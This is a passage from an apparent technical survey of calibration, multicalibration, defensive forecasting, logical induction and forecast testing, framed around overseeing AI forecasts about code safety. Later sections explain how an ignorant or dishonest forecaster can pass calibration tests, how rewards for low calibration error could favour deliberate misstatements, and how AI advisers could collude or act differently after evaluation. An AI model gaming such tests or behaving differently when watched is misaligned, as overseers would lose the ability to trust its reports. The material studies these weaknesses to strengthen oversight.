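The first term is twice the merged bettor's gain, which is never positive. The second is at most 1, because the squares of *p* and 1 − *p* add up to at most 1. After *T* rounds, the squares of the two bettors' total winnings therefore add up to at most *T*, so neither bettor can have won or lost more than √*T*. After 400 questions the limit is 20, or 0.05 per question, even if an opponent chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast.

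The engineer can add bettors that buy only when a change touches login code, or only when a new employee wrote it. The computation for each forecast grows roughly in proportion to the number of bettors, and the limit on their totals rises with the size of their combined stakes. Perdomo and Recht show that with a single bettor that always buys one share, the method amounts to repeating the last outcome, so its average forecast is within 1/*T* of the average outcome.

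The continuity requirement excludes some bettors that can beat the forecaster. Suppose a bettor buys one share when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. An opponent who sees each forecast can make every change forecast below 0.5 safe and every other change unsafe, so this bettor gains at least 0.5 per round. Ordinary calibration needs bettors with similar jumps, because checking it at 0.70 means counting the cases forecast at exactly 0.70 and ignoring those at 0.701. The forecaster can avoid this problem by rounding at random, if the opponent must choose the outcome before seeing the rounded forecast. For example, it can round a forecast of 0.89 to 0.90 with probability 0.8 and to 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.89.

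### How many questions an error of 0.05 takes

The answer depends on how strictly the overseer measures calibration. The figures below are for an average error of 0.05 per question and ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Growth of the total error over *T* questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration | √*T* | 400 |
| Ordinary calibration | between *T*^0.544 and *T*^0.663 | 700 to 7,200 |
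| Multicalibration, when groups may depend on the forecast | *T*^(2/3) | 8,000 |

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains that the exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two kinds of error. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of each outcome and rounds it to one of 20 evenly spaced values. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 0.025, or at most 200 in total over 8,000 questions. If each value gets 400 questions with probabilities near one half, chance typically adds an error of about 10 at each value, or another 200 in total. The sum is 400, or 0.05 per question. More values would reduce the rounding error but leave fewer questions at each value, so chance errors would cancel less. The best number of values grows as *T*^(1/3), which makes the total error grow as *T*^(2/3). The minimax theorem of game theory shows that some forecaster can do as well without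 knowing the probabilities.

Foster and Vohra reached this rate in 1998, and nobody beat it until 2025, when Yuval Dagan and colleagues did so without giving a specific exponent. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first specific exponent, 0.662942288, which lowers the number of questions from 8,000 to about 7,200. They prove that a suitable forecaster exists but don't provide a fast way to run it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient method that also beats 2/3. The best lower bound doesn't rule out that about 700 questions are enough.

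Smooth calibration is easier to achieve because it treats nearby forecasts, such as 0.70 and 0.71, as almost the same. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting keeps the total smooth error below √(2*T*) without random rounding. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026), Ji and Gu prove that no method can improve on the √*T* rate. Using fair coin flips as the outcomes is not enough to prove this. Always forecasting 50% would accumulate an error of about √*T* by chance, but a forecaster can avoid this by adjusting its forecasts slightly to offset earlier errors.

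Ji and Gu's opponent penalizes shading. If there have been more safe outcomes than the forecasts implied, the opponent makes the next safe outcome more likely than 50%. To bring the total back down, the forecaster has to forecast an even higher probability, and a test that compares extreme forecasts with outcomes will show that they are too extreme. If the forecaster lets the total grow instead, the opponent waits until it reaches √*T*/3 and then repeats the same outcome forever, so the total can never shrink.

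The constants matter for an overseer with a few hundred questions. Ji and Gu cite an explicit method that keeps the *calibration distance*, the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, below 2√*T* + 1 over *T* questions. About 1,640 questions are enough for an average distance of 0.05 per question. Their lower bound has such a small constant that it rules out almost nothing at this level of error.

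For multicalibration, the January 2026 lower bound settles the exponent at 2/3 when groups may depend on the forecast. In the proof, the forecaster knows each question's true probability, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The proof needs only three groups: forecasts well above the true probability, forecasts well below it, and forecasts close to it. A forecaster that often moves its forecasts away from the true probabilities accumulates errors in one of the first two groups, while one that reports the true probabilities accumulates chance errors in the third.

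This result matters for honest reporting because methods that beat the 2/3 exponent in ordinary calibration do so by departing from the true probabilities. An overseer who rewarded an AI only for low calibration error could therefore be rewarding small, deliberate misstatements. The three groups remove the advantage of such misstatements, but sorting forecasts into the groups requires the true probabilities, which the overseer normally doesn't know.

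As with a fixed data set, a fixed number of groups that depend only on the case doesn't change the exponent, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of the method for each combination of groups. If the number of groups grows in proportion to *T*, the exponent is again 2/3. With existing methods, adding groups increases the error fairly little, since the error grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, the number of questions needed rises from 8,000 to roughly 145,000.

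An overseer may prefer to correct the AI's forecasts instead of replacing them. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) studies how to bring the calibration error down to ε while raising the average squared error by at most ε². This takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε³, and no method can do better. For a calibration error of 0.05, that is again about 8,000 questions, and the average squared error rises by at most 0.0025. A team that merges 200 changes a day would reach 8,000 in eight working weeks, but an overseer who checks a few dozen major decisions a year would need more than a century.

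These counts assume that answers arrive promptly. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives methods that also work when outcomes are delayed or censored. It shows how to turn any online learning method, which repeatedly adjusts its choices based on past results, into a multicalibrated forecaster. The learner picks a test based on past errors, and a solver then finds a forecast, or a random choice among forecasts, that passes the test on average. To handle delays, the designer can use a learner built for late results.

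### Prices for mathematical statements

Logical induction treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market, where a share in a true statement pays $1. The answers come from a source that publishes more theorems each day, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. In their standard example, the theorems available on day *n* are all the theorems of basic arithmetic that have a proof of at most *n* characters.

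A trader is a program that receives the day number *n* and produces a trading strategy for that day. Its running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and these amounts must vary continuously with the prices, as in defensive forecasting. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the reason with a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would profit at any price the market set.

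A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. Suppose the forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has risked at most $50 by then, and afterward it gains 50 cents on each new share, forever. Until all the answers are in, a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

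The algorithm that sets the prices works as follows:

1. On each day, take a growing number of traders from a list that eventually includes every efficient one.
2. Limit how much each trader can lose, and merge their orders into those of a single "supertrader", giving less weight to traders further down the list.
3. Find prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.
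4. Publish the prices, wait for the day's theorems and repeat.

If any one trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk, the supertrader could too, because the losses of all the other traders are capped. The prices in step 3 prevent the supertrader from doing this, so no trader can. Finding these prices is harder than in defensive forecasting because the algorithm must price many statements at once. A fixed-point theorem, which generalizes the one-dimensional crossing argument, guarantees that suitable prices exist.

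Prices in such a market can reflect a pattern before there is a proof of it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a given input would prove the claim for that input, but may take far too long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large enough *n*, the market prices the claim for input *n* near $1 by day *n*, however long the program takes to finish. They compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures after verifying many earlier ones.

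### Calibration when the answers come late

The calibration theorem for logical inductors covers any sequence of statements that an efficient program can generate, as long as each can be proved or disproved. If the inductor gives infinitely many of these statements a probability near 80% when it forecasts them, and the fraction of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still returns close to 80% infinitely often.

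The exception matters because true answers can come in clusters. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which the first statement depends on one far-off digit of pi, the next 10 on another digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. All the statements in a cluster are true if its digit is even and false otherwise. A forecaster that cannot predict the digits should give each statement 50%, but each new cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The fraction of true statements therefore keeps swinging forever, and the forecaster looks badly calibrated most of the time.

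Another theorem extends calibration to any sequence of statements that an efficient program can select, even if the program uses the market's own prices to choose them. If the fraction of selected statements that are true converges, their average price converges to the same limit. No efficient program can therefore find a lasting bias in the prices of such a selection.

The guarantee no longer depends on the fraction settling down if the selected statements are far enough apart for an efficient program to work out the answer to each one before the market prices the next. The average gap between price and truth in the selection then goes to zero, even if the answers come in clusters. The slower the feedback, the rarer the selected questions must be. If checking a claim about a program takes a year, the engineer can select only one such claim a year.

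### What an overseer could rely on

All of these results show that the prices eventually become good, but they don't give a useful bound on when, which is a severe weakness for oversight. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. A forecaster could publish nonsense for a million days and still satisfy the criterion, so no record an overseer could collect would show a violation. With defensive forecasting, by contrast, an overseer can calculate the largest permitted error after 400 questions and check whether the forecaster has exceeded it.

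The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it has to consider more and more traders and find prices that defeat all of them together. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about. An overseer would want an AI to focus on claims that affect a decision, such as whether a change can crash the payment system.

Claims that are never settled raise a different problem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two statements, neither of which has a proof, although there is a proof that at least one of them is true. Suppose the market prices them at 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in total, whichever statement is true. Such trades force the two prices to add up to at least $1 in the long run. But the prices could be 20 and 80 cents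 or 80 and 20, and no payout will ever show which is better. Another theorem keeps the prices of statements with neither proof nor disproof away from $0 and $1, but it doesn't identify the right price. An overseer who cares about only one of the two statements would therefore learn very little from its price.

### How the three traditions compare

| | Tests | Source of labels | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
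| Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, from a fixed data set | A chosen class of groups or programs of limited size | A labeled sample from the same source as future cases | Multicalibration error ε from about 1/ε³ labels | A search for successful tests, which can be hard for large classes |
| Defensive forecasting | Bettors whose stakes change continuously with the forecast | The outcome of each question, before the next forecast | Average gain of any bettor at most about 1/√*T* after *T* questions | A short search per forecast, with work proportional to the number of bettors |
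| Logical induction | All efficient traders | Proofs, whenever they arrive | No useful rate | Computable, but impractically slow |

These methods are closely related. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting produces outcome indistinguishability on a stream for any test whose dependence on the label is a weighted sum of the bettors' stakes. Farina and Perdomo show that Vovk and colleagues' original algorithm is a special case of their own method for multicalibration.

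Garrabrant and colleagues relate logical induction to earlier work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used prediction markets to build learning algorithms. In informal discussion, alignment researchers have also suggested defensive forecasting as a precursor. The central step in both constructions is to merge all the bettors into one and set prices that leave it with almost nothing to gain. Logical induction does this for every efficient trader at once, which is why it covers patterns nobody thought to test for and why it is so slow.

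## What can people safely do with estimates that pass such tests?

People can treat the forecasts as the true probabilities when they make a decision that the tests cover. Suppose an engineer needs one hour to inspect a code change, and an inspection catches every fault. If the engineer approves an unsafe change without inspecting it, repairs take ten hours. If a change is safe with probability *p*, approving it leads to 10 × (1 − *p*) hours of repairs on average, so the engineer should approve it when *p* is above 0.9 and inspect it when *p* is below 0.9.

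In the earlier example, the repaired forecasts are 0.78 for each of the 400 login changes and 0.98 for each of the other 600. An engineer who trusts these numbers spends 400 hours inspecting the login changes and approves the rest. Of those, 12 are unsafe and take up 120 hours. The total is 520 hours, as the forecasts implied. Approving the login changes would have taken 880 hours instead of 400, and inspecting the others would have taken 600 instead of 120, so the engineer has no reason to regret either choice.

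### Decision calibration

Forecasts are *decision calibrated* if they are right on average among the cases where they lead to the same action. This condition is easier to meet than ordinary calibration. In the example, the forecasts above 0.9 must be right on average as a group, and so must those below 0.9, but the forecasts at any single value don't have to be. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traces the condition to work by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues in 2021.

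Let *y* be 1 if a change is safe and 0 if not, let *U*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a*, and let *s*(*a*) = *U*(*a*, 1) − *U*(*a*, 0) be the amount that depends on the outcome. Forecasts are decision calibrated within ε if, for every action *a*,

|average of (*y* − *p*(*x*)) × 1[*a* is the best action given *p*(*x*)]| ≤ ε.

The average is over all cases, and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the user always takes the best action given the forecast, then switching to another action *b* wherever the forecasts favor *a* can raise the user's average utility by at most |*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*)| × ε.

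The proof starts with the real gain from switching in a single case, which equals the gain that the forecast implies plus (*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*)) × (*y* − *p*(*x*)). The implied gain is never positive, because *a* was the best action given the forecast, and decision calibration limits the average of the second term. In the code example, *s* is 10 for approving and 0 for inspecting, so with ε = 0.01, a switch could save at most 0.1 hours per change on average, or 100 hours over 1,000 changes.

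Like ordinary calibration, this condition allows uninformative forecasts. If every change gets a forecast of 0.9, approving everything and inspecting everything each take 1,000 hours, compared with 520 hours under the repaired forecasts.

The theorem also covers only switches that treat all cases with the same recommendation alike. Of the login changes, 300 don't alter the password-reset procedure, and only 28 of those are unsafe. Approving these 300 would take 280 hours instead of 300, so an engineer who separated them from the rest could save 20 hours. Ruling out such improvements requires calibration within groups.

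### One forecaster for many decisions

A team that maintains payment software might lose 100 hours to each unsafe change, so it should approve only changes whose probability of being safe is above 0.99. Forecasts that are decision calibrated for the first engineer may mislead this team. *Omniprediction* is a guarantee for many users at once, including users whose losses the forecaster's designer didn't know.

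*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the main theorem, which an overlapping group of researchers proved. The theorem applies to a forecaster that is multicalibrated over a class of simple rules, such as "the change touches login code". For any convex loss that doesn't jump abruptly, a user who picks the best action given the forecast does about as well as they would with the best rule in the class for that loss. This holds even if the user could choose the rule after learning the loss and could combine several rules into a weighted sum.

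This is because multicalibration implies that, among changes with a forecast of, say, 0.95, a rule in the class selects no larger a share of the safe changes than of the unsafe ones. Using the rule to decide which of these changes to approve and which to inspect is therefore no better than choosing at random. Choosing at random is no better on average than always taking the better of the two actions, which the user can work out from the forecast and the costs.

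Weaker conditions protect fewer users. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, a forecaster that is calibrated and multiaccurate gives the guarantee only for a restricted family of decisions. Full multicalibration is stronger, but when outcomes fall into more than two categories, the number of labels it needs grows exponentially with the number of categories, according to Gopalan and colleagues. Decision calibration avoids much of this growth when there are few actions, because it imposes only one condition per action.

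These theorems assume that acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome. "This code contains a fault" fits the assumption, but "this code will cause an outage" does not, because an engineer who sees the forecast may fix the code first.

### Finding cases where people know more

Multicalibration can also show where a person should add judgment. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a set of cases indistinguishable to a class of algorithms if no algorithm in the class has output that is noticeably correlated with the outcome within that set. If an expert's opinion is correlated with the outcome there, the expert is adding information about the outcome that none of those algorithms can.

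They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition for reading such images. The outcome label was the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good. But for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported atelectasis, so their outputs could not separate the sick patients in this group from the healthy ones, while all three radiologists could do so to some extent.

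The reported rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. The radiologist was therefore right about 107 patients and the algorithms about 106, so a hospital would gain almost nothing by replacing the algorithms with this radiologist. Combining their verdicts is more useful, because 79% of the patients had a collapsed lung when the radiologist agreed with the algorithms, compared with 49% when the radiologist disagreed. Forecasting these two rates instead of 72% for everyone lowers the average squared error in this sample from 0.203 to 0.187.

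Alur and colleagues prove that this works in general. Within an indistinguishable set, a simple linear forecast based only on the expert's opinion has a lower squared error than every algorithm in the class. The difference is at least four times the squared covariance between opinion and outcome, apart from a small error term.

In a second experiment, people and algorithms judged from photographs whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. A multicalibrated predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human judges. Even so, people's guesses carried information beyond the prediction at every level of the predictor's confidence.

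The X-ray labels are a weakness, since radiologists may agree with other radiologists because they share the same habits. But these radiologists saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who has examined the patient may know more. A person who is less accurate than an AI overall may still improve its forecasts, and an overseer can use the records to find where.

### Confidence scores for language models

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues proposed using multicalibration to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They formed groups by clustering similar questions and answers, and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about the prompt.

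*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second model answered questions about each reasoning text, such as whether the first model had expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. In one set of 87 answers about computer security, a predictor calibrated by topic had given confidences between 70% and 80%, and 75% of the answers were correct. But two errors had canceled out, because only 50% of the answers were correct when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, compared with 91% of the rest.

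The table shows the average Brier penalty on new answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of test questions. Lower is better.

| Confidence scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Calibrated over all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibrated by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
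| Multicalibrated by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary calibration, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of answers with similar scores, accounted for 65% to 86% of the total reduction in the penalty, depending on the question set. The reasoning groups then lowered the penalty by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. They could help even if the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, as long as the text correlates with mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues don't use the scores to train the model, so the method gives it no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

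Results for code look similar. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) tested four methods on programs written by recent open models. It measured accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast (the skill score) and reports a gain of 1.03 over the models' raw probabilities, but only 0.37 over ordinary calibration.

All of these methods need labeled examples that resemble the cases where people will use the scores. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) shows how much calibration can change between settings. It measured the average gap between how confident older models were that their code was secure and how often it was. The gap was three to four times as large for changes to whole software projects as for single functions. Part of the increase arose because the study labeled any change that failed to build as insecure. But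 among changes that did build, the gap was still 4 to 27 percentage points larger than for single functions.

Better calibration doesn't always make scores more useful to the people who see them. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2026) compared confidence scores with developers' decisions to accept suggested code across more than 24 million interactions. A single correction for all developers did not consistently make the scores more useful, although personalized corrections could help when there was enough data on a developer. The outcome label was acceptance, so a score could be well calibrated for acceptance and still be wrong about whether the code works.

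### Multicalibration in production

The largest known deployment is at Meta, where hundreds of models use the method described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) to make more than a million predictions per second. The method repeatedly trains decision trees to correct the forecasts and stops when the corrections no longer help on held-out data. Engineers specify which features matter, such as age and country, and the trees find the groups. Tax and colleagues report that many engineers struggled to define the groups themselves.

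Meta compared the method with Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that fits one S-shaped curve to all scores, in 27 live trials, and the new method was significantly better in 24. On another 120 production models, the average gap between forecast and outcome fell by 54% for the median model. The log loss, which also measures how well forecasts separate positive cases from negative ones, fell by only 1.4%. The gap grew for some models, and for a tenth of them it grew by at least 7.6%. The team investigated a sample of the worst results and traced most of them to mistakes in specifying the training and test data, such as drawing them from different populations.

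Researchers disagree about how often specialized multicalibration algorithms are worth using. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* summarizes an earlier comparison, *When is multicalibration postprocessing necessary* (2024). In that comparison, ordinary training followed by a simple correction such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration on some tasks than setting data aside for a multicalibration algorithm. Isotonic regression fits a single non-decreasing curve from scores to observed rates, without using any groups. Tax and colleagues contest this finding. On 11 public datasets, their method lowered multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression.

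In theory, plain training can be enough to produce well-calibrated forecasts. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) considers networks trained to minimize squared error. If such a network's forecasts were badly calibrated on a simple group, a somewhat larger network could include the correction and achieve a lower squared error. A large network with nearly the lowest possible error for its size should therefore have few such mistakes left. However, the theorem doesn't identify which network sizes have this property, so an overseer still has to test the forecasts, though there may be little to repair.

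### Exchanging estimates until they agree

In the agreement protocols of Collina and colleagues, the AI and the person exchange estimates, instead of the AI issuing one forecast for the person to act on. The AI might say that a change is safe with probability 0.97. The engineer, who knows that the change's author is new to the payment system, replies with 0.80. In earlier conversations where the engineer had just said 0.80 and the AI replied with 0.88, about 88% of the changes proved safe, so the AI now replies with 0.88. They continue until their estimates differ by at most ε, and later they both see the outcome.

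The theorem requires both parties to be *conversation calibrated*. This means that among all conversations in which a party says *v* in a given round just after the other has said *v*′, a fraction *v* of the changes must turn out to be safe. If both do this over a long enough series of conversations, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the conversations.

The proof uses squared error again. If a party is calibrated given both its own estimate and the other's last one, its average squared error is lower than the other's by the average squared difference between the two estimates. So while the estimates still differ by more than ε in more than a fraction δ of conversations, each round reduces the average squared error by more than ε²δ. That error starts at no more than 1, so this can last at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The final estimates are also more accurate than either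 party's first ones.

This limit is far too high for people to rely on, since the engineer and the AI might need 4,000 rounds to agree within 0.05 in 90% of conversations. The limit is 1/(εδ), or 200 rounds for the same numbers, if each party names only its preferred action and they stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. Real conversations may end much sooner.

Collina and colleagues show how to make any AI model approximately conversation calibrated, whoever it talks to, but they assume that the engineer already is. This is a weaker requirement than perfect rationality, but the engineer must still learn how often changes prove safe for each combination of the AI's estimate and their own. If each estimate can take ten values, there are 100 combinations per round. An engineer who defers too readily to the AI, or ignores it, would violate the condition.

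Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two parties have pooled their knowledge. Suppose a change is safe only if two settings match, and each party knows one of them. If the settings are independent coin flips, both parties give the change a 0.5 probability of being safe and agree at once, although together they could be certain. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes a method meant to pool information, which places a stronger condition on both parties and continues each conversation for a fixed number of rounds, even after they agree. Such results depend on how the two parties' information fits together. One sufficient condition is that learning what the AI knows makes the engineer's information less valuable. The example with two settings violates this condition because neither setting is useful without the other.

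### Several advisers with different goals

Agreement protocols assume that both parties report what they believe. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They study a user whose AI advisers each want to steer the user's actions, not to win an argument as the debaters in AI debate do.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's utility for every action and outcome. Suppose a doctor wants what is best for the patient and consults two AIs. Each AI's utility equals the doctor's, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the doctor must choose one of the two sponsors' drugs, the average of the AIs' utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 0.15. Subtracting 0.15 gives the doctor's utility exactly, so the condition holds with ε = 0 even though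 neither AI is aligned with the doctor.

In the simplest version of the model, each adviser commits to a way of conversing. The user evaluates all the advisers and relies on the one that offers the highest expected utility. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own behavior, the user's expected utility is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned adviser.

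The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the user's utility were more than 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. Any adviser could then start behaving like a perfectly aligned one, and the user would choose it and gain more than 2ε. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities stays within ε of the user's utility, so it would rise too. But in an equilibrium no adviser gains from this change, so the average can't rise.

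Collina and colleagues tested the condition with simulated advisers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect advisers. The best weighted mix of advisers had about half the squared error of the best single adviser. When average human film ratings replaced the user's prompt, the mix reduced the error by 71% to 75%, while an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. In opinion polls, mixes of nine language models matched individual respondents better than any one model did. The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually helped a lot.

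The first three experiments only partly support the condition, because they measure average error, while the theorem limits the error for every action and outcome. They also provide little evidence about goals that all advisers share. If both AIs in the medical example got a bonus of 0.3 for prescribing anything rather than nothing, every weighted average would contain the same bias. The smallest possible ε would be 0.15, and the guarantee would fall by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI systems trained on similar data by similar methods might well share such biases.

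Collina and colleagues call their model highly stylized. The user must interpret every adviser's messages correctly, and the advisers must reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. An equilibrium rules out only changes that one adviser makes alone, so the theorem doesn't prevent several advisers from coordinating against the user. The guarantee also requires advisers to keep behaving as they did when the user evaluated them, so an AI that gave good advice during the evaluation and different advice afterward would break it.

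## Can an ignorant or dishonest forecaster pass?

An AI can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the questions, and it can also pass while concealing much of what it knows. Foster and Vohra proved the first point in 1998 with a randomized forecasting method that ends up calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Similarly, the defensive forecaster in the four-change example never looked at the code, but no bettor could win much from it. Such methods are useful to anyone who only wants calibrated forecasts, but an engineer who wants to know whether an AI understands code learns little from its calibration record.

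### How a forecaster that knows nothing can pass

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that this weakness affects a very broad class of tests that give a pass or a fail based on a whole record of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster that reports the true probabilities would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster that knows only the test can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

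The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wants to pass, and an opponent, who picks the outcomes:

1. Suppose the opponent has to move first, by announcing the probability with which they will pick each sequence of outcomes.
2. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of each outcome given the earlier ones. If it reports these probabilities, it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
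3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do just as well if it has to move first, provided it may choose its forecasts at random. So a single random strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent.
4. One option for the opponent is to pick a particular sequence with certainty. The strategy must therefore pass with that probability on each individual sequence.

A test on a single code change shows why an ignorant forecaster needs randomness to pass. Suppose the AI passes if the outcome is the one it considered more likely, and a forecast of 50% counts as "safe". An AI that knows the true probability passes at least half the time. An AI that knows nothing and always makes the same forecast always fails on one of the two outcomes. If it flips a coin to choose between 40% and 60%, it passes half the time on either outcome. Longer tests can pass an AI that knows the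 true probabilities almost every time, but then an AI that knows nothing can pass almost every time too.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a tester who hires an expert by offering a reward for forecasting and a larger penalty if the test rejects the forecasts, hoping that only real experts will accept. Suppose the reward is worth 1, the penalty is worth 5, and the test rejects the truth at most 5% of the time. A real expert can expect at least 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75. Sandroni's theorem guarantees the same minimum to someone who knows nothing, so both accept the offer.

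The forecasts are still safe to use for decisions the tests cover, but an engineer can't infer from a passing result that the AI knows anything the engineer doesn't.

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, has unlimited computing power and learns each outcome before its next forecast. It also assumes that the test judges one forecaster at a time, uses only the forecasts actually made, and must pass a forecaster that reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. Sandroni's proof covers tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of questions, but Shmaya proved a similar result for tests on infinite sequences, which covers practically any test a mathematician would write down.

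A tester can catch ignorant forecasters by changing one of these conditions. The simplest change is to withhold the outcomes until all the forecasts are in. Suppose an AI has to submit the probability that each of 1,000 code changes is safe, all at once. To pass, it needs forecasts near 1 if all the changes are safe and near 0 if all are unsafe. An AI that knows nothing can't be sure of passing, because no single set of forecasts meets both requirements. The tester may also be able to rule out some possibilities in advance. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for outcomes whose order doesn't affect their probability. A forecaster with the true probabilities is likely to pass this test, and no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it.

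### Asking about events that never happened

Another approach is to require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, including those that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of such theories can ensure that ignorant forecasters fail, and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed an explicit one.

Their test starts with a fixed list of outcome sequences. Around each sequence it marks off a set of similar sequences, small enough that the theory gives all these sets together a probability of at most 1/2. It then repeats this with smaller sets and limits of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The test rejects the theory if the real outcome sequence is not on the list but falls into the marked sets at every stage. A true theory has zero probability of being rejected. But whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses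 to pick a theory, there are outcome sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

The basic version of the test needs an infinite sequence of outcomes, although Olszewski and Sandroni also adapt it to finite data. For any finite list of possible worlds, an ignorant forecaster can choose its theory so that it will very probably pass if any of them is real. The test also needs a complete theory, which human forecasters rarely provide, but an overseer with query access could ask a copy of an AI what it would forecast after outcomes that did not occur.

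### Tests that are hard to game

To pass, an ignorant forecaster may also need far more computing power than it has. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can solve very hard problems. A 2006 version of the paper illustrates this with factoring. The outcomes, each 0 or 1, spell out a large number and then what may be its prime factors. The test fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below ε.

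A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails with probability less than ε. This is because each number has only one correct factorization, and the forecaster fails only if that factorization appears when its true probability is below ε. An ignorant forecaster has to pass on every sequence, including those that contain the correct factors, so it must assign those factors a probability of at least ε even though it has seen only the number. Anyone with these forecasts could then factor a large number by sampling digits from them and checking the result. If ε is 0.01, this takes about 100 attempts on average.

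This argument assumes that the forecaster cannot factor large numbers in a reasonable time and that the outcomes might actually contain the prime factors. The second assumption makes the test hard to apply to oversight, because the safety records of code changes don't normally contain prime factors. The forecaster's computational limits don't protect calibration tests in the same way, because, according to *Expressible inspections* (2013), researchers have found an efficient way to game every one of them.

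### Comparing two forecasters

A second forecaster can expose an ignorant one. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proposes a test for comparing two forecasters. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. The forecaster with the larger product wins.

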